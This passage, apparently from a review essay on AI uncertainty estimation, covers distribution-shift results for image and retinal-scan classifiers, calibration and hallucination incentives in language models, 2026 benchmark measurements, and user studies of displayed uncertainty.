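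Ensembles of ten networks did best under strong corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five members, although going up to 50 still helped a little. Size alone doesn't explain the benefit, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals. Two methods that need little extra computation, which apply approximate Bayesian inference only to a network's last layer, did worse than the plain network on shifted images. The ranking on handwritten digits was misleading, because variational inference handled shift best there but was hard to get working on larger problems.

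Seven years later, the ranking is much the same. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) followed the same protocol on CIFAR-10. From clean images to the strongest corruption, the ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.323 for a single network and from 0.007 to 0.206 for an ensemble. The single network's accuracy fell from 94% to 56%. If its confidence was too high throughout, it was still about 88% confident on average. The ensemble was better calibrated, but still not well calibrated. It was right 58% of the time and, on the same assumption, about 78% confident.

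Zamyatin and colleagues were mainly interested in BatchEnsemble, which needs less computation and memory than a standard ensemble because its members share most of their parameters. The members were nearly identical, and the ECE under the strongest corruption was 0.308, close to that of a single network. At least for this method, then, sharing parameters removed most of the disagreement that makes ensembles useful.

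### The retina benchmark

Testing a classifier on images from a new hospital is more realistic than testing it on artificially blurred images, though less convenient. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark based on diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Rudner was joint first author of the paper, which the brief cites for the eye scan example.

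EyePACS, a collection of scans from the United States, supplied 35,126 images for training and 42,670 for testing. Medical experts graded each scan from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). The task was to predict whether the grade was 2 or higher, the point at which guidelines call for a referral to an eye doctor. Band and colleagues compared a plain network with eleven alternatives, including several forms of variational inference, as well as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and averages several runs. Each ensemble had three members.

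The main test was selective prediction. The model ranks the scans by its total uncertainty, the most uncertain ones go to a doctor, and the researchers score the model on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, performance on the remaining scans should improve as more scans go to the doctor. The researchers measured accuracy and AUC, which here is the chance that a random diseased scan gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one.

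In one version, severity shift, the models were trained only on grades 0 to 2 and tested on 3,524 scans of grades 3 and 4. The results were fairly good. The plain network's accuracy rose from 74.4% without referral to 93.2% with half of the scans referred and 98.6% with 70% referred. Monte Carlo dropout did better, rising from 86.4% to 99.5% and then 100%. But the ensemble of plain networks reached only 89.8% with half referred, below the single network, and one variational method was still at 63.9% with 70% referred. The shift was also relatively mild, because severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease.

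The country shift was a harder test. Band and colleagues trained models on the US scans and tested them on 2,929 scans from India, where the patients and cameras were different.

| Method, tested on Indian scans | AUC (%) at 0%, 50% and 70% referral | Accuracy (%) at 0%, 50% and 70% referral |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.2, 80.1, 55.4 | 86.2, 87.6, 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0, 87.4, 65.3 | 86.8, 88.1, 88.2 |
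| Ensemble of plain networks | 94.2, 91.2, 67.4 | 87.5, 92.4, 90.1 |
| Ensemble of mean-field variational networks | 93.2, 94.9, 94.2 | 87.0, 93.7, 94.0 |

With 70% of the scans referred, the plain network ranked the remaining scans only slightly better than chance. Ten of the twelve methods had a lower AUC at that referral rate than with no referral. The two exceptions were the mean-field variational network, which gives each parameter its own independent bell curve, and an ensemble of these networks.

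Accuracy can rise while AUC falls. Suppose 100 scans remain after referral, 90 diseased and 10 healthy, and the model gives all of them nearly the same high score. It is right 90% of the time but doesn't separate the two groups, so its AUC is about 50%. The remaining errors are confident predictions that no doctor will check. For the plain network, even accuracy didn't benefit. About 128 of the 879 remaining scans were wrong, compared with the 121 expected from referring patients at random.

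These results also bear on the brief's claim that a score of 99.9% is no more reliable than one of 95%. On US scans, the plain network's accuracy was 88.6% across all cases and 96.5% on the 30% it was most confident about, so its scores did rank answers by reliability. On Indian scans they didn't. The brief's claim is therefore wrong for familiar data and about right for this shift.

The failure is worrying because it would have been hard to notice. Without referral, the plain network's AUC was higher in India (92.2%) than in the US (87.4%), and essentially every method met the British National Health Service's standard for automated screening on the Indian scans. Calibration error also changed little, with the ECE of the ensemble of plain networks rising from 0.06 to 0.08. Uncertainty didn't mark the Indian scans as unfamiliar either. For ten of the twelve methods, it separated Indian from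 US scans worse than chance, meaning that the models tended to be more certain about the Indian ones.

Testing only on US scans would also have favored the wrong method. The ensemble of dropout networks had the best AUC on US scans, 92.5%, but fell to 62.3% in India at 70% referral. The mean-field ensemble, which performed so well in India, had an AUC of 85.4% in the US, lower than the plain network's.

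Band and colleagues checked whether a different mix of disease grades was the cause. Resampling the Indian scans to match the US mix helped only slightly, so the remaining possible causes are the equipment, the patients or something else about the images. Small choices made a large difference. A different blur setting in the image preparation raised the plain ensemble's AUC at 70% referral from 67.4% to 82.2%. Using some Indian scans to choose each method's settings, though not to train it, helped several methods. The average AUC across all referral rates rose from 76.2% to 95.3% for an ensemble of radial variational networks, a variant of the mean-field kind, while the plain ensemble's stayed at 80.7%.

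The phrase "in most settings" holds up quite well as a comparison with the plain network. Nine of the eleven alternatives had a lower ECE on the US scans, and nine did on the Indian scans and on the severe cases. All eleven also had a higher AUC than the plain network in India at 70% referral, though some of the margins were small. But a policymaker will not understand success to mean a result that is only less bad than 55.4%.

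In their discussion of deterministic methods, Rudner and Toner warn that a scan classifier may fail in a hospital with different equipment. They present this as a possibility and don't mention that Rudner's own benchmark had found such a failure, in ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods as well. The omission is strange, since the result would have been the best evidence for their warning and a needed qualification of "in most settings".

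### A newer retinal model

A larger pretrained model doesn't automatically solve this. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) added new last layers to RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images, and trained only those layers. This time the Indian scans were the in-distribution data. The best result came from a layer designed to become less certain as an image's features move away from the training examples. With this layer, the model had an AUC of 0.97, and after it referred 73 of 366 scans, it missed no diseased patient among the rest.

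Mardhani then applied the same layer, without retraining, to DDR, another public collection of retinal scans. AUC fell to 0.58, and the model missed 616 of 844 diseased cases. Referring the 20% of cases with the highest entropy caught 97 of those missed cases and left 519, while random referral would have caught about 123. A different uncertainty signal did a little better than chance, catching 138 and leaving 478.

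This small study has one author and tested the transfer of only one kind of layer between datasets. A Bayesian last layer trained on DDR itself did much better: it missed 129 cases, and referring 20% of the scans reduced the misses to 72. Lowering the threshold for calling a scan diseased could also eliminate the misses, but for an ordinary last layer this meant false alarms for 928 of 1,034 healthy patients. A clinic that buys such a system therefore needs labelled scans of its own, at least to check whether the referrals are better than random.

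## Studies of language models and their users

A retinal classifier has two possible answers, so its score for one of them can serve as its confidence. A language model has no short list of answers and writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, giving a probability to every possible next one. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the pieces chosen. This product is a poor measure of confidence because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Rudner and Toner give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris". If a model gives the first wording 50% and the second 40%, no single reply gets more than 50%, even though the model puts 90% on Paris.

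### Early methods

The brief cites two papers on this problem, both of which tested models much weaker than today's. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. This turns an open question into one with two possible answers, so the wording matters much less. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, and their self-assessment improved when they were first shown several of their own answers to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they could answer a question correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predictions were poorly calibrated on them, much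 like those of image classifiers under distribution shift.

In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar sampled several replies to the same question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured the entropy of the groups. They treated two replies as having the same meaning if each implied the other. Suppose five of ten replies are "Paris", four are "It's Paris" and one is "Lyon". The entropy is 1.36 bits across the wordings but 0.47 bits across the meanings. On question-answering datasets, this measure was better than comparable methods at predicting whether the model was right.

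OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different wrong dates for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. The method would probably catch this error because the answers varied. If the chatbot had repeated one wrong date every time, the entropy would have been zero and the method would have missed the error. An ensemble can fail in the same way when all its members are confidently wrong.

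Users normally see neither of these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities inside a model from the confidence it states in words and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly in another. They also point out that models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that the later training that turns them into assistants worsens their calibration, even when it improves accuracy. Assistants are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. This raises doubts about Kadavath and colleagues' method, which relies on a model judging its own answers.

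### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce confident falsehoods because training and testing reward guessing. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they distinguish the origin of these errors from their persistence.

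The errors originate in next-word prediction, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only get them from text that mentions them. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how often the model will meet a fact it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, a model's error rate on such facts satisfies

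$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, *m* is 364. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18%. National capitals all appear many times, so *s* is about zero and the formula gives no reason to expect errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely supports this relationship.

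Good calibration makes the bound higher. The term δ concerns the probabilities with which the model produces text, not a confidence score beside an answer. A model that gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday. If it picks one date and states it as a fact, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but if it imitates text in which people usually give the date, it will do so less often than it should.

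Later training partly corrects this. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because of how developers compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They examined ten influential tests and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an admission may score lower than an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

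They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The second, GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were instructed to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Guessing on nearly all of the questions it had declined raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

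The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If abstaining scores zero and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model that has probability *p* of being right can expect a guess to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. If the model is 60% confident in an answer, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

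Penalizing errors is an old idea, used in many school exams, but telling the model the penalty is newer. Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty would give developers a reason to adopt a simple technique against guessing, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score without and with the technique.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Score, with a stated penalty of 1 |
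|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The technique lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every model's score when the penalty was applied. This supports the claim about incentives, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model on the new scores, so how much less such a model would guess is unknown. They also concede that real users rarely state how serious an error would be.

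A stated penalty also helps only if the model has a decent estimate of *p*. Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the rule to them didn't remove this overconfidence, though better incentives might eventually lead developers to fix it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would rather have every benchmark report calibration next to its main score, though they consider the two proposals compatible. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence in each answer has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right and reports 0% has the worst possible calibration error. The first model's 0% is a useful warning, but only to users who read it and act on it.

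### Measurements from 2026

Some tests now count guesses separately. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The differences between leading models are very large. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate on an older set of questions had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra.

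The rate can mislead because its denominator shrinks as a model gets more questions right. A model that gets 95% right and guesses wrongly on the other 5% has a rate of 100%. It therefore helps to look at errors as a share of all questions, which can be calculated from accuracy and the firm's net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, which together with its 11% rate implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

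Kalai and colleagues want the main rankings to change, and the overall index from Artificial Analysis (2026) has changed a little. Its October version gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and not hallucinating a weight of 5%. If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, it would discourage some guessing. For example, a model that gets 60% right and has a hallucination rate of 30% would raise its index with another guess only if that guess had more than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

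Abstaining is a yes-or-no decision, but the brief imagines a chatbot that shows a confidence score beside each answer. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, which they kept private, on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability that it was right.

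Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 each, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Newer models were therefore not always better, though larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved the score by only 0.04. They also tested one person, who had internet access and a minute per question. This person was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, where a constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The Brier scores are almost equal, but the person was considerably better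 at telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because a successful search leaves little doubt. One volunteer is of course not much of a human baseline.

A larger study with older models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), found that overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The researchers gave six sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose convenient results afterwards. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

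People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise because confidence changes too little with difficulty. A model whose stated confidence was always 80% would be 20 points overconfident on a test where it got 60% right and 15 points underconfident on one where it got 95% right. Average overconfidence across several tests therefore depends on which tests the researchers chose.

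Michael and colleagues varied difficulty alone by having the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities come from US life tables. For guesses to within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. The five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated over the whole set than the six others, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. For every ten points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the others.

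### Good ranking with bad calibration

Reasoning models may still be unable to predict which of the hardest problems they can solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using differential equations. The model had to estimate its probability of settling each one and include only those it put at 50% or higher. It then worked on them for about three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or because their statements were defective.

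The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs that a computer checked. That is a remarkable result for research mathematics, but the forecasts were far too high, averaging 61.7% against a success rate of 10.3%.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
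| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Weighting each gap by its number of problems gives an ECE of 44.6 ÷ 87 = 0.513, as published. The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would give.

Yet the forecasts ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714 (random ranking would give 0.5). The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to try the problems with the highest forecasts first, but not to rely on the percentages as probabilities of success.

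Subtracting 50 points from every forecast would remove most of the calibration error without changing the AUC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts. Always forecasting 10.3% would give good calibration but no ranking, like the clinic model that always answers "20%". Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Based on these results, one could read any forecast below 70% as about 5% and any forecast from 70% to 89% as about 24%. But this correction might not hold for another field or a newer model, and the hard-easy effect suggests it would be far too pessimistic for easier problems.

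The evidence that the model ranks problems well is also weaker than the evidence that it is overconfident. With only nine successes, a rough 95% interval for the AUC runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, and some of the solved problems shared a method. Selecting problems that the model rated highly probably exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because it will have overrated many of them. But this can hardly explain a gap of 51 points.

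### What people do with displayed uncertainty

According to CSET's summary of the brief, good uncertainty estimates can stop people from relying too heavily on AI. For their advice on displaying uncertainty, Rudner and Toner cite two experiments, neither of which involved a chatbot. Jung and colleagues (2015) had 73 people drive an electric car that showed its remaining range either as a single number or as a blurred band. The blurred band improved the drivers' experience and their driving. Kay and colleagues (2016) compared ways of showing on a phone when a bus might arrive. One display used dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time, so that people could count dots to estimate their chances of catching the bus. People's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times less with the dots than with a smooth curve.

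These are sensible sources for the claim that design matters, but weak support for the claim about overreliance. Neither study asked people to spot a false answer, and a driver who sees a blurred range still has to decide how far to trust it. The bus study also found only a modest improvement in how consistently people read a chart.

Kim and colleagues (2024) tested overreliance more directly. In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to do better because they followed fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The wording of a warning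 can therefore affect how well it works, which supports Rudner and Toner's emphasis on design.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a language model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, which they took from its own probabilities. People's estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At least some of the information users need was therefore already in the model, but its usual explanations did not convey it.

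Hedging also has drawbacks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people tend to double-check a right answer if it sounds hesitant, and that hedges are uninformative if a model hedges on everything. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges on 30, which the user then checks. If 15 of the hedged answers are wrong, the user catches three quarters of the errors and checks 15 right answers unnecessarily. If the chatbot hedges at random, the user catches six errors on average and checks 24 right answers unnecessarily. The user relies less on the chatbot in both cases, but more of the checking goes to wrong answers in the first.

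In both experiments with language models, the researchers handled this step for the user by controlling the wording. In ordinary use, the warning comes from the model, and a bad warning can increase overreliance. A mathematician who trusted Sol Ultra's average forecast of 62% would expect 54 of the 87 conjectures to be settled and might put aside other work to wait for them.
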